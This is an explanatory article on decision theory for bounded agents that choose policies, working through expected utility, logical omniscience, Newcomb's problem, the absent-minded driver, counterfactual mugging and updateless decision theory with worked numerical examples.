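# Bounded rational agents that choose policies under inductive uncertainty

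## What are policies, bounded agents and inductive uncertainty?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it does not know for certain what its choices will lead to. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The textbook agent has unlimited powers of reasoning, is separate from the world it acts on, and chooses its actions one at a time as occasions arise. A bounded agent is more realistic, because it has limited time and memory for calculation. It also starts out ignorant of the world and of much of mathematics, so it must learn from a growing record of cases. Some theorists hold that such an agent should choose a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation it may meet, rather than weigh each action separately.

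Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have built several mathematical models of agents like this. The models share a small vocabulary, mostly from ordinary decision theory, and theorists usually test them on two puzzles, Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Actions, histories and policies

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the simplest kind of agent to a man playing a video game. He presses buttons on a controller, sees pictures appear on the screen, and presses more buttons in response. Each button press is an action, which is what the agent does at one decision point. Each picture is an observation. The history at any moment is the full record of actions and observations so far.

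*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) defines a policy as a function that takes any history the agent may have and returns its next action. The paper considers only policies that return one definite action. Other models also allow randomised policies, which return a probability for each action.

Even very short problems have many policies. Suppose a delivery driver makes two trips and takes either the highway or the back road on each. Between trips, the driver hears on the radio whether the highway is clear or jammed. Before the first trip, the history is empty. Before the second, there are four possible histories, since either road on the first trip can be followed by either report. A policy assigns a road to each of these five histories, so there are 2⁵ = 32 policies.

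Many of the 32 policies differ only in instructions the driver never uses. For example, a policy that puts the driver on the highway in the morning also includes instructions for the afternoon after a morning on the back road, which never happens if the driver follows the policy. Without the unused instructions, a policy specifies one road for the morning, one for the afternoon if the highway is clear, and one for the afternoon if it is jammed. That leaves 2³ = 8 distinct ways to behave, although the driver never has more than two actions to choose from at a time. A third trip, after a second piece of news, raises the 8 to 128 and the 32 to more than two million.

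### Expected utility

To compare policies, an agent needs a measure of how much it wants each outcome, which decision theorists call utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to assign utilities with a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Amsterdam is given utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1. Bangkok has utility 3/4 if the person is indifferent between going there for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. The zero and the unit are arbitrary and only the relative distances matter, so a theorist can rescale any bounded set of utilities to lie between 0 and 1, and several of the models use this range.

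The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Here a is the option, the sum runs over the possible outcomes, and U(o) is the utility of outcome o. The standard advice is to take the option with the highest expected utility.

An option can be a policy as well as an action. Suppose the driver thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the highway will be clear in the afternoon. The highway is worth 1 when clear and 0 when jammed, the back road is worth 0.6 either way, and the morning trip is worth the same on both roads. Always taking the highway in the afternoon then has an expected utility of 0.7, and always taking the back road has 0.6. Taking the highway if it is clear and the back road if it is jammed has 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, the highest of the three. A driver who made no plan and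 picked the better road after hearing the traffic news would behave the same way. But choosing a policy and choosing each action separately can lead to different behavior when an outcome depends on what the agent would have done after an observation it never made.

### Logical omniscience

The formula needs probabilities, and under the standard rules of probability every logical truth has probability 1 and every contradiction has probability 0. An agent that obeys those rules is never in doubt about a calculation. The assumption that an agent knows every consequence of what it knows, including the result of every computation, is called logical omniscience.

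*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses a bet to show what is wrong with the classical theory. One option pays the value of the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of pi in binary, either 1 or 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. A logically omniscient agent knows the digit, so it takes the bet if the digit is 1 and the 0.6 if it is 0. A real agent almost certainly cannot work the digit out. It seems sensible for such an agent to treat the digit like a fair coin, value the bet at 0.5, and take the 0.6. But that reasoning gives a mathematical fact a probability of one half, which the classical theory forbids. It also assumes that no feasible shortcut beats guessing, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no result that settles whether one exists.

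In a 1967 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the statistician Leonard Savage remarked that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage suspected that any attempt to allow for the cost of thinking would end in paradox, but could not prove it. I. J. Good later proposed replacing the question about the digit with one about an accomplice who knows the digit and only partly describes it. The bettor can be uncertain about the accomplice without breaking any rule, but that is a different question. Other statisticians kept omniscience as the ideal and devised an index of how far a reasoner falls short of it. Neither approach explains why the bettor should settle on a probability of one half and not some other number.

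Agents often lack the time to derive facts that follow from what they already know. Remote digits of pi are a clear example, but the same problem arises in finding the shortest route through a long list of cities, planning ahead in a two-player game and judging whether a cipher is safe. Demski and Garrabrant add that a real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, so it cannot hold a complete and accurate model of that world. If the world also contains predictions of the agent, assuming that the agent is omniscient can lead to a contradiction.

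### What "bounded rationality" means here

Herbert Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" in the 1950s as part of his case against the perfectly rational "economic man" of neoclassical economics. He wanted a conception of rational behaviour that fitted the information and computing power that organisms have. People have since used the term for both descriptive theories, which predict what people choose, mistakes included, and normative theories, which set the standard for evaluating a choice. Similarly, a psychologist may study how children add, but the axioms of arithmetic determine whether a sum is right.

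Models of bounded agents that choose policies are normative. They are attempts to state a standard that an agent with limited computing power can meet, so evidence of human errors would neither support nor refute them. The limits are computational and not especially human. Oesterheld and colleagues, whose theory measures limits by the number of steps a computation takes, point out that most people find it hard to divide 1 by 17, which is trivial for a computer.

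### Inductive uncertainty

It is hard to state a standard of good reasoning for a single bet on a digit, because an agent that guesses 1 and wins may have been lucky. The usual remedy is to look at a long sequence of cases. In the set-up that Oesterheld and colleagues use, the agent faces one decision problem after another. In each, it picks from a finite list of options and receives a reward between 0 and 1. It sees only the reward of the option it took, and it can use everything that has happened so far to make its next choice.

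Inductive uncertainty is uncertainty that an agent reduces by learning from such a record. It may concern the world, such as how often the highway is jammed, or computations that the agent has not finished, such as distant digits of pi. The idea is most useful for unfinished computations. An agent that has seen many bets on digits it could not compute can notice that they paid off about half the time and value the next bet accordingly, much as it would a bet on a coin flip.

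The standard then applies to what the agent learns to do, often only in the limit as the number of problems grows without end. If the digits really are unpredictable for an agent with its resources, it must eventually treat them as even bets, but it need not start out that way. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a fresh digit and a sure 0.6, and wrongly takes the digit in the first thousand rounds. It loses about 0.1 a round, or 100 in all. Averaged over a million rounds, the loss is 0.0001 a round, and the average keeps shrinking towards zero as the rounds continue. An agent that errs for a billion rounds and then stops also meets the standard, so the guarantee does not limit how badly an agent does at any particular time. Oesterheld and colleagues accept this weakness. A theory that showed how to make the best use of, say, ten hours of computing on any problem would be more useful, but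 in their view no such theory can exist.

### Newcomb's problem and two decision theories

The phrase "o if a" in the expected-utility formula is ambiguous. Everyone agrees that the probabilities of outcomes must depend on the option chosen. A student who reasons "either I will pass or I will fail, and in both cases studying is wasted effort" has forgotten that studying changes the chance of passing. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that the probabilities can depend on the option in two different ways.

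*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives a version of Newcomb's problem in which a transparent box holds $1,000 and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted the agent would leave the $1,000 behind. The predictor has been right 99% of the time, and the agent knows all this.

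| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let dollars stand for utility, and let the 99% hold for both kinds of chooser. The calculation, which Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) also sets out, goes as follows:

- Expectation given that the agent takes only the opaque box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000.
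- Expectation given that it takes both: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

Under evidential decision theory, an agent treats each action as evidence and calculates the probability of each outcome given that action. It then chooses the action with the highest expected utility under those probabilities, which here is taking only the opaque box.

Under causal decision theory, an agent calculates each action's expected utility from what the action would cause, holding fixed its probabilities for everything the action cannot causally affect. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which here means taking both boxes.

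Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes however accurate the predictor is. If p is the probability that the million is already in the box, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more for any p. With these sums, evidential decision theory recommends taking one box once the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%, because that choice then has the higher conditional expectation. Everitt and colleagues argue that this low threshold makes the problem less exotic than it seems, since employers, spouses and parents all predict other people's choices rather better than chance.

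People who favour taking one box argue that those who do so nearly always leave with a million. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a good reply in favour of taking both. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted you to get as much money as possible would advise you to take both, whatever was inside. Evidential decision theory also has trouble with other problems. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, imagines a gene that makes people more likely both to enjoy coffee and to develop cancer. Drinking coffee is then evidence of the gene, so the evidential agent gives up coffee, although this doesn't change whether it has the gene. Some evidential theorists answer that an agent who already knows how much it wants coffee learns nothing more from drinking it, but the versions of the theory that rely on this answer recommend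 taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. In a 2009 survey that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% of 931 philosophers favoured two boxes and 21.3% favoured one.

Both theories take probabilities as given. A bounded learner has the harder task of estimating a figure like 99% itself, and Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no formal account in the philosophical literature of how an agent should arrive at the conditional probabilities it needs. This question arises in every Newcomb-like problem, a decision problem whose outcome depends on both the agent's action and a prediction of its choice or policy.

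### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The other standard puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, has two agents who each choose whether to cooperate or defect without hearing from the other. In the story that gives the game its name, they are prisoners questioned separately, who cooperate by staying silent and defect by confessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that only the order of the payoffs matters to the basic dilemma, so the payoffs here can be numbers between 0 and 1. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

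| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 1 |
| Defect | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting pays 0.2 more. Yet if both defect they get 0.2 each, when they could have had 0.8.

Now suppose the players think alike and know it. David Lewis observed in 1979 that each player then faces a Newcomb problem, with the other player's move in place of the predictor's guess (also covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*). If a player is 90% sure that the other will make the same move, the conditional expectation is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 for cooperating and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 for defecting, so an evidential agent cooperates. A causal agent defects because its move cannot affect the other player's, and defecting yields 0.2 more whichever move the other player makes.

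## When does choosing a policy differ from choosing each action?

An agent can choose a whole policy before anything happens, or it can choose the best action at each decision point. Both methods usually lead to the same behaviour. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) restates a well-known result about agents with perfect recall, which remember everything they have observed and done. For such an agent, a plan is optimal at the outset if and only if the agent never reaches a point where another plan for the rest of the problem looks better.

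The result depends on three other assumptions. The agent's preferences stay the same throughout. Its environment responds to what it does, not to predictions of what it would do. And when the agent evaluates an early action, it correctly predicts its later choices.

### Working backwards through a small tree

Suppose a delivery driver needs a day pass to use the highway in the afternoon. The pass costs 0.15 and is sold only in the morning. Everything else is the same as in the earlier example, where the highway has a 0.7 chance of being clear, the back road is worth 0.6, and the driver hears the traffic report before setting off.

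Backward induction starts with the last choices. A driver with a pass takes the highway if it is clear (1 against 0.6) and the back road if it is jammed (0.6 against 0). As before, this plan is worth 0.88, so buying the pass is worth 0.88 − 0.15 = 0.73. Without the pass, the driver can only take the back road, which is worth 0.6, so the driver buys the pass.

Comparing whole policies gives the same answer:

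| Behaviour | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Buy the pass, take the highway only if clear | 0.73 |
| Do not buy, take the back road | 0.60 |
| Buy the pass, always take the highway | 0.55 |
| Buy the pass, always take the back road | 0.45 |
| Buy the pass, take the highway only if jammed | 0.27 |

The methods agree because the value of the afternoon is a sum with a separate term for each report. The policy does not affect the chance of either report, and the road it assigns to one report does not affect the other's term. Choosing the best road for each report therefore maximises the sum. The methods agree only on what the agent actually does, since an optimal policy can contain foolish instructions for histories that never arise.

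A change in preferences is the textbook reason that choosing a policy differs from choosing each action. Suppose the driver is always hungry by the afternoon and the highway has a good restaurant, so that even a jammed highway then seems worth 0.7. With a pass, the driver would take the highway in any traffic, which is worth only 0.55 by the morning's standards. A driver who foresees this does not buy the pass and gets 0.6. The policy worth 0.73 is still one of the options, but a driver who picks each road when the time comes cannot carry it out. A mistaken forecast can have the same effect even if preferences stay the same. If the driver wrongly expects to take the highway out of habit, the pass again seems worth 0.55 and the driver does not buy it.

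### When the agent forgets

Forgetting can leave an agent with a poor plan in which each action is the best response to the others. Suppose someone hides a spare key under the doormat or under a flowerpot and will later forget which. Finding the key is worth 1 if it is under the flowerpot and 0.5 if it is under the doormat, where thieves look first. Looking in the wrong place is worth 0. A person who expects to look under the doormat does best to hide the key there, and a person who believes the key is there does best to look there. The person can escape this plan by reconsidering both steps together while hiding the key. Piccione and Rubinstein discuss a problem with this structure.

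Reconsidering the rest of the plan does not always lead an agent to the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that it does if the agent never passes through the same decision point twice without being able to tell the visits apart, and never forgets a difference in its experience that chance produced. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) gives an example where an agent that picks the best action at each point separately can end up with 2, although the best plan is worth almost 2.5.

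Piccione and Rubinstein's most discussed example, the absent-minded driver, violates the condition about repeated visits. Before leaving a bar, a man plans his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a dangerous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he passes both, he must spend the night at a motel (payoff 1). The exits look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one, he will not remember whether he has already passed another.

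Since he cannot tell the exits apart, his policy is a single number, the probability p of continuing at any exit. Its value is

V(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

The slope, 4 − 6p, is zero at p = 2/3, where V is 4/3. If he cannot randomise, his best policy is to continue every time, which yields 1. An agent that never visits the same decision point twice does not need to randomise, because some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any randomised one.

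Suppose the driver cannot randomise and has planned to continue. When he reaches an exit, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, because his plan takes him past both. Leaving now has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, and continuing gives him 1. He now wants to leave, although his tastes have not changed and he always knew he would reach an exit.

Randomising does not remove the conflict. On the plan p = 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he supposes that he can now choose a new p for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

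0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p)

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to abandon his plan. The only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, by the original calculation.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry argue that there is no paradox, because a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there and must take his behaviour at the other exit as given. Suppose he expects to follow the plan p = 2/3 at the other exit. Leaving now is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 as well, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

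The slope of V helps explain the difference. A small increase in p at the first exit alone changes the expected payoff at a rate of 4 − 3p, and one at the second exit alone changes it at a rate of −3p. These rates add up to the slope of V, 4 − 6p. A driver who thinks he controls both this exit and any later one counts the second exit's effect twice, once when he imagines being at the first exit and again when he imagines being at the second. His sum is 4 − 9p, which is zero at p = 4/9. If he thinks he controls only the present exit, he counts each effect once and gets p = 2/3.

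This is a good reason to prefer 2/3, but it does not settle what the driver controls. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, a reply to their critics, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) ask why the driver should think that changing his mind now is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also object to treating him as two independent agents, as Itzhak Gilboa did in the same debate. Two such agents could agree that one leaves and the other continues, for an average payoff of 2, which no plan open to the driver achieves. Piccione and Rubinstein think it is obviously right to commit to the plan made at the bar, but they have no firm view on how to resolve the conflict at the exit.

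Evidential decision theory can also support the original plan. An evidential driver treats his choice as settling what he does at both exits. If he gives each complete trip its original probability, however many exits it passes, he calculates V(p) again at the exit. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) show more generally that any plan that is best beforehand passes the evidential test, and any plan that passes the evidential test also passes the causal test that Aumann and colleagues favour. Neither converse holds. In one of their games, the best plan is worth 5/4, a plan worth 1 passes both tests, and a plan worth 0 passes only the causal test. Passing these tests at the decision point therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan is best.

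### When the environment predicts the agent

Choosing a policy can differ from choosing each action even if the agent forgets nothing, because someone else may predict how the agent will act. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes a blackmailer who has a wealthy computer program's source code and can predict it perfectly. The blackmailer can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays $100 million, but will release it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, paying saves the program at least $50 million, but a program whose policy is to refuse never faces the threat. The probability of seeing the virus released depends on how the agent would respond, so the agent cannot treat that probability as fixed when it compares policies.

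In counterfactual mugging, the payoff after one observation depends on the action the agent would take after a different one. Nesov's forum post *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a perfectly honest and accurate predictor, Omega, who has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks you for $100. After heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You had not heard of the offer before the toss, and you will never meet Omega again.

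| | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy of paying after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Policy of refusing after tails | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After tails, refusing is $100 better than paying. Evidential and causal agents that have updated on the result both refuse, because neither gives any weight to heads. The conflict between choosing a policy and choosing each action is sharper here than in Newcomb's problem, where an evidential agent takes one box without considering policies.

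The structure does not require a supernatural predictor. Demski and Garrabrant describe an equivalent card game in which Bob only has to understand how Alice thinks. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability q that the card is high, and Alice loses q² dollars. If she draws a low card, she can avoid any loss by showing it. But if Bob knows that she shows low cards, he can tell that a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar on every high card and 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time.

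### The argument for acting on the earlier policy

Soares and Fallenstein defend choosing by policy in general. Applied to counterfactual mugging, the case for paying can be set out in five steps:

1. Before the toss, the policy of paying has the higher expected utility by the agent's own probabilities and preferences.
2. An agent that knew of the offer in time, and could bind itself, would therefore bind itself to pay.
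3. Omega rewards any agent that would pay, whether or not something forces it to. An agent that pays by its own choice gets the same benefit as one that signed a contract.
4. "After each observation, do whatever then looks best" is itself a policy, so an agent that chooses among all policies can always select it. From the prior standpoint, the agent's view before it takes in the observation, choosing by policy is therefore never worse and is sometimes better.
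5. The right test of a choice is how well the policy behind it does from the prior standpoint.

An agent that accepts all five steps pays the $100. It is updateless, meaning that it follows the policy that looks best under its prior even after it has observed more. The first four steps are little more than arithmetic, and most of the dispute is about the fifth.

The obvious objection to paying is that the agent already knows it has lost the toss. Nesov concedes that paying then seems absurd, since the $10,000 is out of reach whatever the agent does. A commenter on Nesov's post points out that precommitment by definition happens beforehand. The agent now has information that its earlier self lacked, and a rational agent is supposed to use new information. Unlike people who take one box in Newcomb's problem, who can point to their winnings, everyone who pays Omega after tails ends up $100 poorer.

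One reply is that refusing is unstable, because an agent that expected such offers and could rewrite itself would become one that pays. But the objector can agree that the change would have been worth making earlier and still deny that an agent who never made it is bound to pay. Soares and Fallenstein also find that a causal agent will rewrite itself to do well against predictors who examine it later, but not against a predictor who already has a copy of its original code, since nothing it does now can affect that copy.

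A better reply changes the game so that Omega makes an offer whichever way the coin lands. After heads, it asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after tails. After tails, it asks for $100 and then pays $10,000 if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that ignores the outcome that did not happen refuses either way and gets nothing, while an agent that would pay after either outcome is certain to gain $9,900. This is strong evidence against the principle that an agent should disregard what it would have done in circumstances it knows did not occur. It does not show that an agent should pay in the original problem, where an agent that pays after tails gets nothing back.

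One can also deny that the agent knows it has lost. If Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, an agent that hears "tails" may be inside the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) apply this idea to Newcomb's problem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. A causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real prefers taking one box by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. In counterfactual mugging, if Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails, the same reasoning favours paying by $4,950, the same figure as before the toss. Cooper and colleagues prove that a causal agent with suitable beliefs about where it is can accept the best policy whenever the predicted behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's own probabilities. If the predicted behaviour jumps, in some cases no reasonable beliefs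 of this kind lead the agent to accept that policy. The reply is also weaker when Omega can predict without a simulation, perhaps just by checking which decision theory the agent follows.

Another worry is that a different predictor might reward people who refuse. Commenters describe one called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would not have paid Omega. If the agent will meet No-mega with probability q and otherwise Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. The best policy therefore depends heavily on the prior, though this does not refute updateless choice. An updateless agent whose prior favoured No-mega would refuse to pay even after meeting Omega, and it could not use what it had since learned to change its policy.

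The arguments for updateless choice are strongest when the agent actually had a prior standpoint that covered the situation. Demski and Garrabrant note that the approach makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation, which is very difficult for a bounded agent. The prior standpoint is even harder to identify when the "coin" is a mathematical fact that the agent could have worked out.

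### Choosing a rule to save computation

Even an agent with perfect memory and no predictors around it has another reason to choose a rule, because working out the best action afresh in every case takes time. Finding a good rule can take a long time too. Tewolde and colleagues note that, with perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best plan in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, even deciding whether any plan reaches a given value is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient general method.

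Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian leave the search to the agent's designer in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). Their standard, bounded optimality, applies to the program that runs the agent. Given a machine M and a class of environments E, the designer wants the program

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among those that M can run

where V is the expected utility of running l on M in E. Thinking time counts automatically, because the world moves on while the program computes. On a mail-sorting line, for instance, a program that reads every address perfectly can do worse than a cruder one if letters go past while it is thinking. Since the exact optimum is often too hard to find, Russell and Subramanian also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it would match the best program when given a machine faster by some constant factor.

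Bounded optimality does not by itself favour updateless behaviour. The best program may use every observation it receives to revise its beliefs, and with unlimited computing power and no predictors it would behave just like an agent that chose each action separately. But if the environments include an Omega who reads programs before tossing the coin, the designer will prefer a program that pays, because of Omega's prediction rather than any limits on computation.

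In Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass's *I Don't Want to Think About It Now* (2010), a decision-maker chooses an algorithm, and utility depends on the state of the world, the algorithm's output and the resources it uses. In one example, the algorithm can say whether a given number is prime or decline to answer for a small, certain gain. Suppose a correct answer adds 10 to utility, a wrong one subtracts 10 and declining adds 1. A reliable test is then worth running only if the resources it uses reduce utility by less than 9. If testing long numbers reduces utility more, a good algorithm checks the length first, tests short numbers and declines long ones.

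Such an algorithm is a policy, but it responds to observations in the ordinary way. An updateless agent would still have reason to pay Omega even if computation used no resources. Halpern and Pass count only the resources used to run the algorithm, not those used to choose it, so they do not fully answer Savage's worry about the effort of thinking.

In *Rule-Rationality versus Act-Rationality* (2008), Robert Aumann argued that people follow rules learned through evolution and experience rather than maximising utility in each act. On his account, these rules generally work well in common situations but can work badly in unusual ones. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People often reject small offers even when the game is anonymous and happens only once. Aumann argued that they are following a rule of refusing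 insulting offers, which works well in ordinary life because a reputation for accepting such offers is harmful.

According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, updateless agents also refuse small offers in the ultimatum game, but they do so because the proposer may predict the refusal and offer more. If an updateless agent knew that the proposer could not predict it and that nobody would learn of its choice, it would take the small offer. A person following Aumann's rule would still refuse, because the rule is too coarse to make an exception for that case.

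## What can an agent believe about its own future choices?

To value an early action, an agent needs some view of what it will do afterwards. The delivery driver deciding whether to buy a highway pass can assume that it will later choose the best road, as backward induction does. It can also compare whole plans, each of which fixes the afternoon's choice. Both methods give a value of 0.73 with the pass and 0.60 without it. A more cautious driver can assign probabilities to its later choices, as it does to the traffic. If it expects to choose well with probability 0.8 and to take the highway out of habit with probability 0.2, the pass has a value of 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.694. The driver still buys the pass, and would decline only if the probability of habit rose above about 0.72.

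In this example, the driver's later behaviour affects only what the pass is worth. In a Newcomb-like problem, an agent's later behaviour is also evidence about the world, and the agent has to decide how much of that evidence to use.

### A hidden state behind actions and observations

Everitt and colleagues give the agent a probability distribution μ that covers its own actions as well as its observations. A hidden state s, which the agent cannot see directly, influences both. In Newcomb's problem, s is the content of the opaque box. The probability of a hidden state together with a history is

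μ(s, history) = μ(s) × Π μ(aᵢ | s, h) × μ(eᵢ | s, h, aᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the action at step i, eᵢ is the observation that follows, h is the history before that step, and Π multiplies the factors for all the steps. The factor μ(aᵢ | s, h) is the agent's self-model, the part of its beliefs that assigns probabilities to its own actions. With a 99% accurate predictor, for example, the self-model assigns probability 0.99 to taking one box if that box is full and 0.01 if it is empty.

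The self-model must give every available action a positive probability in every hidden state. Calculating the probability of an observation given an action involves dividing by the probability of the action, so the result is undefined for an action the agent is certain not to take. The self-model therefore treats the action as uncertain, even though the agent's policy picks one definite action. Everitt and colleagues accept this mismatch and assume only that μ is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent.

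The agent lives for a fixed number of steps and wants the largest total utility. The value of taking action a after history h, and following policy π from then on, is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

The sum runs over the possible next observations e, u(e) is the utility that e brings, and V(h, a, e) is the value of carrying on with π. Three decision theories differ only in the probability P(e):

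- Action-conditioned evidential theory uses μ(e | h, a), the probability of e given the next action.
- Policy-conditioned evidential theory uses the probability of e given the next action and given that the agent follows π at every later step too.
- Causal theory uses μ(e | h, do(a)), where "do" marks an intervention that sets the action without treating it as evidence about s.

In all three, the agent's past actions are part of h and so count as evidence. The policy must also pick the action with the highest value after every history, so the agent cannot adopt a plan it would later want to abandon.

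One might expect a policy version of causal theory as well, in which the agent intervenes on all its later actions at once. It would give the same answers. Under such an intervention, the factors μ(aᵢ | s, h) drop out of the product, and the probability of the next observation is

Σ μ(s | h) × μ(e | s, h, a) × (sum over all later observations of their probabilities)

where the outer sum runs over the hidden states. The bracket equals 1 for every hidden state, because the agent is bound to observe something at each later step, and what remains is the formula for do(a). In the evidential version, the factors for later actions stay in the product. They usually differ between hidden states, so they change what the agent expects to see next.

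Causal decision theory, unlike evidential decision theory, depends on which uncertainty the modeller puts into the hidden state. If the modeller treats all of it as ordinary chance and leaves a single hidden state, a causal agent behaves exactly like an action-conditioned evidential one. Everitt and colleagues knew of no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state and which should be treated as chance.

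### Newcomb's problem with a look inside

In one of their examples, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. The box is equally likely to be full or empty, the predictor is 99% accurate, and the decision to look says nothing about the contents. The values in dollars are:

| Policy | Action-conditioned | Policy-conditioned | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
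| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Look, take one box only if empty | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |
| Look, take one box only if full | 500,500 | 500,500 | 500,500 |

The top row shows how the evidential theories differ. An action-conditioned agent that is about to look assigns a probability of 0.5 to the box being full, so it values the policy at 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,000. A policy-conditioned agent also takes into account that it will take one box whatever it sees. This is strong evidence that the box is full, so it values the policy at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.

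However, neither agent would carry out this policy. Once the agent has seen the contents, its choice is no longer evidence about them, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The only policy involving looking that it would follow is therefore to look and then take both boxes, which is worth $501,000 to the action-conditioned agent and $11,000 to the policy-conditioned agent. Both evidential agents refuse to look, and would pay up to $489,000 and $979,000 respectively to avoid free information. A causal agent doesn't care whether it looks, since it takes both boxes anyway.

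Conditioning on a policy does not make an agent updateless. An updateless agent would look and still take one box, because that policy is as good as any under its prior. The policy-conditioned agent values the policy just as highly, but its later self updates on what it saw and chooses again.

The evidential theories recommend different actions in a second example, about a parasite that makes people want to stroke cats. Half of all agents have it. Illness has a value of −10, and seeing a doctor, who can prevent it, has a value of −4. Without the doctor, a healthy agent always meets a kitten and an infected one does so with probability 0.2. Stroking the kitten is worth 1, but infected agents do it with probability 0.8 and healthy ones with probability 0.2. Stroking is therefore evidence of infection, and both evidential agents would refrain. The action-conditioned agent values skipping the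 doctor at 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −4.29, where 0.4 is the chance of being ill and meeting no kitten, and 1/21 is the chance of illness after meeting a kitten and leaving it alone. This is worse than −4, so the agent sees the doctor. The policy-conditioned agent treats its future restraint as evidence of health even before it meets a kitten. This lowers the 0.4 to 10/31 and raises the value of skipping the doctor to −3.55, so the agent skips the doctor.

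That result depends on a technicality. The model requires an action at every step, so an agent that meets no kitten still takes a meaningless second action, and the self-model gives the planned action a probability of one half. If the self-model made that action nearly certain, skipping the doctor would be worth about −5.12 and the policy-conditioned agent would go to the doctor. The formula does not quite capture the idea of learning from what one would do, because it conditions only on actions in histories that occur, and most infected agents never meet a kitten.

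### Learning to predict oneself

Everitt and colleagues give the agent μ in advance, but a learner has to find out from experience how it behaves. One way to avoid this problem is to have no self-model, as in AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI learns a weighted mixture of all computable environments and plans on the assumption that it will act optimally at every later step. No computer can do this planning in full.

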